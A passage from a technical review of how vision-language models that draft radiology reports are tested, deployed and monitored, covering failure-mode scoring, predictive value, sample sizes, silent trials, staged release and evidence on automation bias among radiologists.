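| Monitor | Gradual decline, late diagnoses, effects of updates | Errors that nobody looks for | The error rate stays above its limit after attempts to correct it |

### Fixing the intended use

Suppose a company wants to sell a VLM that drafts reports on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, for a radiologist who examines every X-ray before signing. This intended use determines much of the testing. The test set needs emergency patients, including those X-rayed lying down. Images of children and multiple-choice questions are irrelevant.

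*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends defining who receives the output, when the model runs, what information it has, what action follows and how staff will manage errors. According to the review, an accurate system may not fit into a hospital's routine, while a moderately accurate one can be valuable if it safely prioritizes patients for a scarce confirmatory test.

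The definition should cover the exact input, including any text. *ModaLens* showed that a written report can make MedGemma less responsive to the X-ray. The effect was 12.4 percentage points when the image came first and 7.8 when the text came first. A company that plans to send the patient's previous report along with the X-ray therefore has to test the model with previous reports, in the order and format it will use in the clinic.

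A team may narrow the intended use after a bad result, for example by excluding X-rays taken in bed. That is often sensible, but the team then needs to test the narrower product on new cases. Otherwise it could keep removing the patients on whom the model failed until the score looked good.

### Ranking failures by severity, frequency and detection

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis to decide which failures to deal with first. A group that includes radiologists, technicians and software engineers lists the possible failures and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The group then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number for each failure.

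Take a draft that places a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The group might give it a severity of 9, because a doctor could put a drain into the healthy side of the chest. If the error is uncommon but a busy reader could overlook it, the group might score its frequency 3 and its difficulty of detection 6:

9 × 3 × 6 = 162.

The company then adds an automatic laterality check, which lowers the difficulty of detection to 2:

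9 × 3 × 2 = 54.

The check works differently for different images. For an X-ray of one knee, software can compare the side in the draft with the side in the examination record. A chest X-ray shows both lungs, so the record doesn't help, and the check needs a separate program to locate the abnormality. The group should not lower the score to 2 until it has deliberately run wrong-side drafts through the check and counted how many it caught. It should also add the check's own faults to the list, including false alerts, because staff will learn to click past the alerts if most are false.

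The priority number fell by two-thirds, but the risk may have fallen by much more or much less, because the scores are only ranks and the distance between 2 and 6 has no fixed meaning. If a 6 means that staff miss 30% of these errors and a 2 means they miss 2%, the check reduces the errors that get through by a factor of 15. If the group's scale equates a 6 with 10% and a 2 with 8%, the check barely helps.

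Failures of very different severity can also get the same number. A draft that says "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe" might score 2 for severity, 9 for frequency and 3 for detection, which also multiply to 54. Few doctors would consider that error as serious as a drain in the wrong side of the chest. The numbers are useful for deciding what to discuss first, but a team should give every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 its own test and safeguard, even if the product of its three scores is low.

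The next table does this for the main ways VLMs fail. The pass criteria are examples for the chest X-ray product, and a real team would agree on its own criteria with the clinicians who treat these patients.

| Failure | Test | Example of a pass criterion | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without an image | Send 300 requests with the image missing and no mention of this in the prompt | No diagnosis in any reply | Software confirms that an image has loaded before it calls the model |
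| Answer that ignores the image | Swap in X-rays from other patients with the same and the opposite finding | Answers follow the finding in at least 90% of swaps | Radiologist examines the X-ray before seeing the draft |
| Wrong side | 300 X-rays with a finding on one side only | No wrong-side statement | Automatic laterality check |
| Unusual anatomy | Matched images of typical and unusual anatomy | Accuracy on unusual anatomy within 5 points of typical | Radiologist confirms the anatomy separately |
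| Confusion of similar conditions | Confirmed cases of each condition, with a full confusion matrix | Sensitivity for the more dangerous condition reliably above 90% | Draft names the dangerous alternative and the test that would settle it |
| Answer that changes with wording or image order | Five rewordings and several image orders per case | Flip rate below 2%, with the image-swap test also passed | Software fixes the wording and order |
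| Unequal accuracy between patient groups | Missed findings and false alarms for each group | No group more than 5 points worse than the average | Separate thresholds where suitable, or a narrower intended use |
| Confident error | Accuracy among the most confident answers | At least 98% correct | Hide the confidence figure if it fails, and send uncertain cases to a person |
| Misleading text in the image or record | Add text that contradicts the X-ray | No change in diagnosis in 300 cases | Remove or isolate text before the model receives the image |

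By design, only one of these safeguards relies on wording in the output, and none relies on an instruction to the model. In *ModaLens*, warning the model that the written report might be wrong changed its rate of altered answers by only 0.28 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with one that had a different label, the warned model's answer matched the new X-ray in 8.49% of cases.

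### Predictive value depends on how common the disease is

Developers often test on sets where half the patients have the disease, because this gives enough cases of both kinds. The resulting positive predictive value can be far too optimistic for a hospital. It is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients with the disease. The table applies a sensitivity and specificity of 90% to 10,000 patients.

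| Prevalence | Correct positive reports | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

At a prevalence of 1%, a radiologist would see eleven false alarms for every correct one. Specificity would have to be about 99.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Only 10 of the model's 8,920 negative reports (0.1%) would be wrong, but a program that never reported the disease would also be wrong in only 1% of its negative reports.

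A test set with a higher proportion of diseased patients than the hospitals see can still be used to measure sensitivity and specificity, and the team can then calculate the predictive value from the prevalence at each hospital. This works only if the test patients resemble the hospital's patients in other ways. Large, obvious pneumothoraces will make sensitivity look too high, and healthy volunteers will do the same for specificity, because emergency patients without a pneumothorax often have some other abnormality.

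### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model makes no wrong-side errors on 300 X-rays. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A team that sees no errors in 300 cases can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

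All 300 cases must be ones where the error could happen. A model cannot report an abnormality on the wrong side if the X-ray shows none, unless it invents one. The cases must also be independent, so ten questions about each of 30 patients do not count as 300 cases. A model that misreads an X-ray will probably get several questions about it wrong.

Rare conditions make a model's miss rate much harder to measure. For example, only about six in 3,000 consecutive abdominal scans would show a horseshoe kidney. If the model recognised all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. Collecting 300 such cases from consecutive patients would take about 150,000 scans, so a team has to search hospital archives for rare conditions and report those results separately.

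For an ordinary accuracy figure, the team can choose the number of cases from the precision it needs. If sensitivity is p and the test set has n patients with the disease, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n].

If sensitivity is 90%, testing 30 patients who have the disease gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points, and testing 138 gives a margin of 5. The number of healthy patients does not affect this margin, so a test set of 10,000 X-rays can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if few of them show the disease. The same calculation applies to each patient group the team wants to compare.

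Public question sets cannot supply these cases. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* reports that the sets specialists annotate by hand are small, while the large sets come from websites and journals that developers also use for training. A high score on a large set may therefore reflect memorization. Cases from a hospital's private archive reduce this risk, as long as nobody sends them to a developer who could train on them.

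### Selected images and full scans

A CT or MRI scan can contain hundreds of slices, but many tests give the model only one or two that a radiologist has picked. In those tests, the radiologist has already done part of the diagnosis by finding the abnormality.

In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 360 routine cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, giving them the patient's history with either the key images or the full scans. The typical case had two key images and 163 frames of scan. Each model listed five possible diagnoses. Two radiologists graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness, and the researchers multiplied the grade by a weight that fell from 1.0 for first place on the list to 0.2 for fifth. A complete diagnosis in third place, for example, earned 3 × 0.6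 = 1.8. The case's score was the highest of the five results.

All eight models that could process the full set of frames scored lower with it than with the key images. The drop ranged from 5.3% for a small Qwen model to 31.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, whose score fell from 0.79 to 0.54. With one frame in five, eight of the ten models still did worse than with the key images. The full scans still helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 0.70 with all the frames and 0.52 with the history alone. The authors conclude that the models had trouble finding the important slices.

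False alarms are another reason to expect worse results on full scans. Suppose a model wrongly reports an abnormality in 1% of normal slices. In a scan with 162 normal slices, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶², or 80%, if the errors were independent. Neighbouring slices look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but even a low false-alarm rate per slice can lead to an unacceptable rate per scan.

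Part of the drop that Wu and colleagues found may come from how they prepared the scans. They converted the scans to compressed video with fixed brightness and contrast, while a radiologist can adjust both and view the body from several directions. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and o3, are also old. Newer models that accept original scan files may show a smaller drop, and a developer can check this by testing its model on the same cases as original files and as compressed video.

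The study also compared the routine cases with 360 published teaching cases. With key images, o3 scored 1.14 and InternVL3-78B 0.48 on the teaching cases, but their scores on the routine cases were close, at 0.79 and 0.75. o3's lead over GPT-4o, a model without extended reasoning, shrank from 0.33 on the teaching cases to 0.02 on the routine ones. The teaching cases had been online for years, so some models may have trained on them. The two sets were also in different languages, and rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases but 8.6% of the routine ones.

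To test whether language affected the results, the researchers translated the Chinese patient histories into English. All ten models scored lower on the translations, so Chinese does not seem to have held them back, although the translation may have lost information. Whatever the cause, a hospital that chose a model based on its results on the teaching cases would have expected a large advantage that nearly disappeared on ordinary patients.

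### Testing at outside hospitals

Once the model passes on stored cases, the team should freeze the model, its prompt and any thresholds, then run it on external test sets. MedGemma's drop of about 30 percentage points outside Boston shows how much results can vary between sites. *Vision-language models in diagnostic imaging* (Dutta, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature up to May 2025, found that VLM research generally lacked external validation on varied data from several institutions.

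The team should assess the model's results at each hospital separately. Suppose the model finds 94 of 100 cases of pneumothorax at one hospital, 93 of 100 at another and 71 of 100 at a third. The combined sensitivity is 86%, which would meet a minimum of 85%, but the model misses almost three in ten cases at the third hospital. The cause might be older scanners, sicker patients or different labelling. If the team then trains the model on that hospital's X-rays, it needs to test the new version at another outside hospital.

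Evaluators also need to report results for difficult cases separately. Dutta and colleagues report that, in one study, experts found 77.7% of AI-written reports for routine cases acceptable, but accuracy declined significantly in complex cases. A hospital with many complex patients could get much worse results than the overall average.

The reference standard can also differ between hospitals. If one hospital confirms pneumothorax with CT and another relies on the original X-ray report, a difference in measured accuracy may come from how the diagnosis was confirmed rather than from the model.

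### Running silently on live cases

Stored cases are usually complete and in order. *TRIAGE* notes that clinicians in a working hospital face time pressure, interruptions and incomplete information, and that image quality varies, so tests on stored cases can substantially overestimate how reliable a system will be. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on new patients but hides its output from everyone who treats them. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, describe silent trials as a critical phase that has received less attention than software development or formal clinical evaluation.

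The hospital should use a locked version of the model. It can then measure accuracy on consecutive patients, how often images or other data are missing, how long each answer takes and how many alerts staff would have received. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds checks for bias between patient groups. It also requires stress tests to be done and documented before anyone uses the output in care. These tests use difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants or anatomy absent from the training data.

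The length of the trial depends on how common the disease is. If a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and 1% show a pneumothorax, it will need about 69 days to collect the 138 cases required to estimate sensitivity to within 5 points. A two-week trial could reveal slow responses and missing images but would include too few cases to estimate sensitivity precisely.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as correct. The radiologist's signed report is a convenient standard, but radiologists miss findings too. If experts review only the cases where the model and the report disagree, they won't catch findings that both missed. They should also review a random sample of cases where the two agree.

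The hidden output will sometimes correctly identify an urgent finding that the radiologist missed. Telling the treating doctor would mean the output was no longer hidden for that patient, but withholding the finding could allow harm to the patient. The team needs a rule for these cases before the trial begins. For example, a clinician outside the treating team could review disagreements about urgent findings the same day, contact the doctor if necessary and record each intervention.

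*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't show whether the product saves time or changes decisions, because nobody acts on the output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting, and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them. CANAIRI, an international project, is writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), written by members of that project, identifies a lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap. A silent trial at one hospital therefore doesn't replace one elsewhere, though a hospital with the same scanners and similar patients could reasonably run a shorter trial.

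### Releasing in stages

Once clinicians see the model's drafts, errors can reach patients. The hospital can limit the harm by starting with one department and a few radiologists, who write down their own findings before opening the draft. If this goes well, use can expand to night shifts, then other departments, and finally other hospitals. Testing whether doctors make better decisions with the drafts than without them requires reader studies and clinical trials with a comparison group.

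Early success is weak evidence that rare errors are absent. If a product makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 drafts, the chance of seeing at least one in the first 300 is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%, so the hospital would probably finish the first stage without an incident. It should therefore use the same 3-divided-by-n rule to set the size of each stage from the error rate it wants to rule out, and keep the strictest safeguards until it has seen enough cases.

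Some results should stop the release even if average accuracy is high. One example is a signed report that names the wrong side of the body, because both the laterality check and the radiologist missed the error. The hospital should suspend the product, find out why both missed it, and repeat the relevant tests before using the product again. It can suspend the product quickly only if staff have practised working without the drafts and someone on duty has the authority to switch it off.

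### What published studies test and report

Most hospitals can't run all these tests themselves, so they have to judge a developer's published evidence. *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) examined 34 peer-reviewed studies of medical VLMs published between January 2022 and March 2026, and recorded which of eight aspects of trustworthiness each study evaluated.

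| Aspect | Studies that evaluated it |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 14 (41.2%) |
| Hallucination | 9 (26.5%) |
| Performance on a different kind of data | 6 (17.6%) |
| Visual grounding (whether answers rest on the image) | 5 (14.7%) |
| Interpretability | 4 (11.8%) |
| Fairness | 4 (11.8%) |
| Calibration | 2 (5.9%) |
| Safety | 2 (5.9%) |

Only five studies (14.7%) used any image-reliance control, such as removing or swapping the image, and four (11.8%) analysed results by patient subgroup. The figures for VLM research as a whole could be even lower, because the review included only studies that evaluated at least one of the eight aspects. But it counted 29 preprints separately, and much of the work on missing images first appeared as preprints.

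Sadanandan and colleagues then propose the Minimum Trustworthiness Evaluation Checklist (MiTEC), whose eight items should help authors, reviewers and regulators judge whether a study tested more than accuracy. They see the largest gaps in grounding controls, calibration, fairness analysis and safeguards for deployment. The checklist is too new for anyone to know whether it improves studies.

Older guidelines cover different stages of research.

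| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of AI | Intended use and user, sample size, severity of disease, differences between outside and training data |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging, including how researchers built the model | Data sources, reference standard, training method, external testing, analysis of errors |
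| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use in live patient care | Who used the system, how they used it, safety problems |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of AI | Software version, handling of poor images, skills that users need, analysis of errors |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an existing checklist for diagnostic tests. The 2024 version of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues, has 44 items. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation", which machine-learning researchers often use for adjusting a model during development, and recommend "external testing" for tests on data from another institution.

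All four guidelines govern what authors report, so an inadequate study can still follow them completely. Authors who tested 20 patients comply if they give that number and explain how they chose it. STARD-AI asks for details of error analysis and fairness assessments only "if undertaken", so a study with neither can also comply. One research team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has no page reference for sample size or for error and fairness analysis. The main benefit of such a checklist is that readers can see from the blanks what to ask about.

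Tejani and colleagues note that some researchers have used CLAIM to score papers, although it was not designed for that. Claims to have followed it also need checking. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* reports that, in a review of papers that cited CLAIM, 59% of those that claimed to follow it gave no proof. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

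No single measure can replace this reading. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* compared 13 studies and found that four included evaluation by human experts and none reported how long the model took to answer. A hospital that needs urgent reports within minutes could not tell from these studies whether a product is fast enough.

### Monitoring after release

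A product that passed every test can still perform worse later if the hospital buys a new scanner, starts treating different patients or changes the way its doctors write requests. Monitoring should detect such a decline early, using measures that do not depend on someone happening to notice an error.

Edits to draft reports are the quickest source of information. Software can compare each draft with the signed version and sort the changes into added findings, deleted findings, changes of side and changes of wording. If radiologists normally correct the side in 2 of every 1,000 drafts, the hospital would expect about 10 such corrections in a month with 5,000 drafts. Twenty or more would happen by chance in roughly one month in 300, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate.

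A fall in edits is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or radiologists may have started to trust it and check less carefully. To find out which, the hospital can ask a second radiologist to read a random sample of the X-rays without seeing the drafts. If edits have fallen but the second radiologist's readings show as many errors in the model's drafts as before, the first radiologists are probably missing them.

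Delayed diagnoses can reveal findings that both the model and the radiologist missed. The hospital can look for patients who were diagnosed with lung cancer or a fracture after a radiologist signed a report describing their X-ray as normal, and have experts re-examine that X-ray. Some misses will take a year or more to appear, since a missed lung nodule may not cause symptoms before then. Radiologists also missed findings before the hospital bought the product, so the hospital needs the rate from that earlier period for comparison. It will still lose track of patients who go elsewhere for treatment.

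Every update to the model needs new tests, even when a regulator has agreed in advance to that type of change. The hospital or developer should keep a private set of cases and run both the old and new versions on it. As with reworded questions, overall accuracy can hide changed answers. If an update corrects 30 errors but introduces 20 new ones, several of them missed cases of pneumothorax, the hospital could reasonably reject it. The team should add fresh cases regularly, because developers who repeatedly adjust a model to the same cases will eventually overfit it to them.

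Thirunavukarasu and colleagues warn that when a product is built on another company's model, that company may change the model without notice or withdraw it. One precaution is to send the same 50 or so test images to the model every day and compare the answers with earlier ones, allowing for the usual variation between runs. A contract that fixes the model version gives better protection, and an open model on the hospital's own computers changes only when the hospital changes it. A new prompt, image-compression setting or laterality check can also alter the results, so the relevant tests should be run after each of these changes.

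Before the release, a hospital should name the person who will review the figures each month and write down the error rate at which that person must withdraw the product. The studies reviewed in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* repeatedly recommend clear ownership, ways for staff to report problems and rules for retiring a model, but the review found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice.

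## What happens when clinicians work from AI drafts

Testing does not remove every error, so developers and hospitals usually also promise that a clinician will check each answer before anyone acts on it. For example, according to MedTech Dive, Aidoc's First Read drafts a chest X-ray report and a radiologist reviews it.

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies question whether radiologists and software will catch each other's mistakes, as they can in theory. The societies cite evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Some radiologists do the opposite and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

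### How a draft changes the reading

Suppose an X-ray shows a small nodule behind a rib. If the AI draft mentions it, a radiologist who would have overlooked it will probably look again and find it. If the draft instead reports a nodule where two blood vessels merely cross, the radiologist may look there expecting a nodule and leave the error in the report. If the draft describes clear lungs, nothing in it directs the radiologist to the rib.

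The omission is the hardest of these errors to catch, because checking each sentence of the draft against the image does not reveal it. The radiologist has to search the whole X-ray as if there were no draft, which limits how much time the draft can save.

Whether drafts reduce missed findings depends on how the radiologist responds to omissions:

final miss rate = m × a + (1 − m) × b,

where m is the share of findings that the draft omits, a is the share of those omitted findings that the radiologist also misses, and b is the share of correctly drafted findings that the radiologist deletes.

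Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of findings when working alone and never deletes a correct finding from the draft (b = 0). If the draft also omits 10% of findings, and its omissions don't affect the radiologist's search, the final miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the radiologist trusts the draft and misses 60% of what it omits (a = 0.6), the rate is 6%, which is still better than working alone. With a weaker draft that omits 20% of findings, the same trust produces a miss rate of 12%, which is worse than working alone. Even without automation bias, a can be high, because a nodule that is hard for software to detect is often hard for people too.

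The best drafts contain about as many errors as radiologists' own reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found wrong sentences in 12.3% of drafts from the MAIRA-X system and 11.0% of reports by radiologists. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes another chest X-ray study, in which evaluators recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. A radiologist who works from such drafts has to find a wrong sentence in about one draft in eight, and may be tempted to look less closely after a run of correct ones.

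### Wrong advice and the reader's experience

Researchers measure automation bias in reader studies, in which clinicians read similar cases with and without the software, or with right and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

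Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial product and its real mistakes. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with the software's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. The last two columns of the table show how often the radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at those false markings.

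| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with false AI marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experienced readers were less easily misled by AI errors in both studies, but the aneurysm study was the only one in which they were not misled at all. Each percentage in that study comes from just 30 ratings. The results may differ because a specialist can follow a marked vessel and see that it is a loop, whereas choosing between two BI-RADS categories is often a matter of judgement. The mammography figures come from an artificial setting in which 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so they are unsuitable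 for predicting error rates in a clinic.

The aneurysm software also helped the inexperienced readers, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although this drop could be due to chance. With the false markings, they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times, compared with 9 times without them. Two radiologists told the researchers that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a marking even if they doubted it.

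Kim, Schramm and colleagues chose scans based on the software's true and false markings, so the experiment mainly concerns false alarms. But many of the readers assumed the company had designed the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. That attitude would increase *a*, the share of omitted findings that the reader also misses.

Reporting only average accuracy can hide the harm caused by wrong AI decisions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI decision and a map of the areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If an AI with these effects were right 90% of the time, average accuracy would still rise by 0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8, or 11.6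 points.

None of these three experiments used written drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent text plausibly makes automation bias worse, but that the studies it found did not test this directly. In the Seoul study, better explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions, which is consistent with this idea.

### Drafts in routine care at Northwestern

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists who used AI drafts to report real patients' X-rays at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, between November 2023 and April 2024. The team built the model in-house for this one task and trained it on about 4.2 million X-ray studies from their own hospitals. It has about 211 million parameters, far fewer than MedGemma's 4 billion. For each patient, the model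 received the new X-ray, the most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part, the name of the examination and the reason for it. Only fully qualified radiologists could use the drafts, and they had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently.

The researchers compared 23,960 X-ray studies, half reported with a draft and half reported by the same radiologists before they first used one. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error is wide, so the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

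However, radiologists chose when to use the draft template rather than being assigned it at random, so they may have used it more often when the draft looked good or the X-ray was simple. Timing also started when the radiologist opened the X-ray, so it included examining the image as well as dictating the report. A shorter time might mean less dictation, which is the aim, or less time examining the image.

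*Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025) reports that Samir Abboud, one of the study's authors, felt the tool had "doubled our efficiency". Doubling efficiency would have cut the time by 50%, which is more than the average saving, though some individuals may have gained more than the average. Hospitals should therefore measure the saving rather than ask staff to estimate it.

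Radiologists rated 800 reports, 400 from each period, without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or wording. This is reassuring about common errors, but the sample was too small to rule out an increase in rare ones. If 2% of ordinary reports contained a critical mistake and drafts doubled that to 4%, a simple comparison of the two groups would detect the change less than half the time. Radiologists also issued about as many corrections after signing (17 with drafts and 16 before), but these counts leave out errors that nobody noticed.

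The radiologists' edits are some evidence that they did not simply accept the drafts. For a typical chest X-ray, the words they changed, added or deleted came to 31% of the draft's length, compared with 63% for other X-rays. Many of these edits may have been stylistic.

The team also used the drafts to search for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. This part ran silently, so no clinician saw the alerts. Among 97,651 studies, 33 met the criteria and the system caught 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could be from about 56% to 85%.

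The specificity of 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because only about one study in 3,000 had such a pneumothorax, and a program that never raised an alert would have a specificity of 100%. The number and accuracy of the alerts are more informative. The system raised only 78, about one a day, and 56 of them (72%) were for a real pneumothorax. The alerts were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the treating team. An alert might have kept one patient from going home from the emergency department with a large pneumothorax that the preliminary reading had missed. The hospital called the patient back six hours later.

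In eight of the nine cases the system missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft ruled out a significant one. A hurried reader would find it easiest to agree with the draft in these cases.

### Smaller studies and company results

Planting errors in drafts directly tests whether radiologists correct them. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, gave three readers 20 chest CT scans. Each reader worked from a draft on some scans and from a standard normal template on the others. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and added one to three errors to half of the drafts.

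Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 without (about 11 in 29). This difference in errors could easily be due to chance, and so could the absence of any visible harm from the planted errors. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, which would help a reader check an invented finding but not notice a missing one. Several of the researchers, including the senior author, work for a company that develops radiology AI.

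*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a study that found larger time savings. Drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and radiologists became better at detecting several findings. For example, their sensitivity for a widened outline of the structures in the middle of the chest rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. These results deserve a closer look because the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

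The same review describes 18,680 chest X-rays that radiologists read with or without an AI tool. The time saving came entirely from X-rays on which the AI had found nothing, where reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. If draft reports save time in the same way, radiologists will spend the least time on the X-rays where a finding could be missing from the draft.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists independently read each patient's X-ray, one with a draft from a model called Janus-Pro-CXR and one without. The Northwestern study did not make this same-patient comparison. Reports that started as drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others, and agreed slightly better with expert review (4.30 against 4.14). Differences between patients cannot explain these gains, but differences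 between the two groups of junior radiologists could explain some of them. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before anyone used them, so the scores do not show whether the final reports were better.

In November 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results for First Read, which is still investigational. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had involved the software. The table gives the rates from Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

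| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc describes the improvements as relative reductions of 45% and 31%, which amount to 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. These gains would be valuable if the drafts caused them. The sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, unless one of the groups was very small.

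The conclusion depends on why each case was read with or without First Read, which the rates do not show. Unless Aidoc assigned cases at random, the more careful radiologists may have adopted the software first, or radiologists may have used it on easier scans. The totals also combine every kind of discrepancy, so a fall in missed findings could hide a rise in false ones. Nor do they separate the cases in which the draft was wrong. Aidoc has acknowledged that generative AI can cause errors and automation bias in reporting (Hall, 2026, *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

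The evidence for Cognita's chest X-ray model is thinner. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita's parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, cites preliminary internal data in which radiologists were 18% more efficient and detected various findings 16% to 65% better. If these are relative gains, a 65% improvement could mean very different levels of performance, such as finding 33 of 100 abnormalities instead of 20, or 99 instead of 60.

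### Whether the two sets of errors cancel out

According to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), a late-2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate. That argument contradicts the idea behind human review, that a second reader removes some of the first reader's mistakes.

A chatbot may reinforce a clinician's mistaken suspicion, because clinicians often include their suspicion in the question. In tests by Mayer and colleagues, a wrong suggestion about normal anatomy nearly halved GPT-5's accuracy. If a doctor types "I think this is a tumour", the chatbot may agree even when the image does not support it, and the doctor may then take that agreement as independent confirmation. Software that drafts a report before the radiologist has looked at the image cannot be influenced by the radiologist's suspicion,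 but it can be influenced by the referring doctor's suspicion in the request.

The randomised trials closest to this question used written cases instead of images. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All could consult GPT-4o on six cases, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice that one group received. That group scored significantly lower, despite their training and even though using the advice was optional. The other group received error-free advice, so the trial measured the effect of the errors, not whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

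Some researchers propose removing the person, citing evidence that people and AI work badly together. Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue in JAMA that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, human correction is likely to make the results worse, Medical Economics reports. In an earlier trial that fits this view, access to GPT-4 did not improve the diagnoses of 50 physicians, while GPT-4 alone did better, according to NEJM Clinician.

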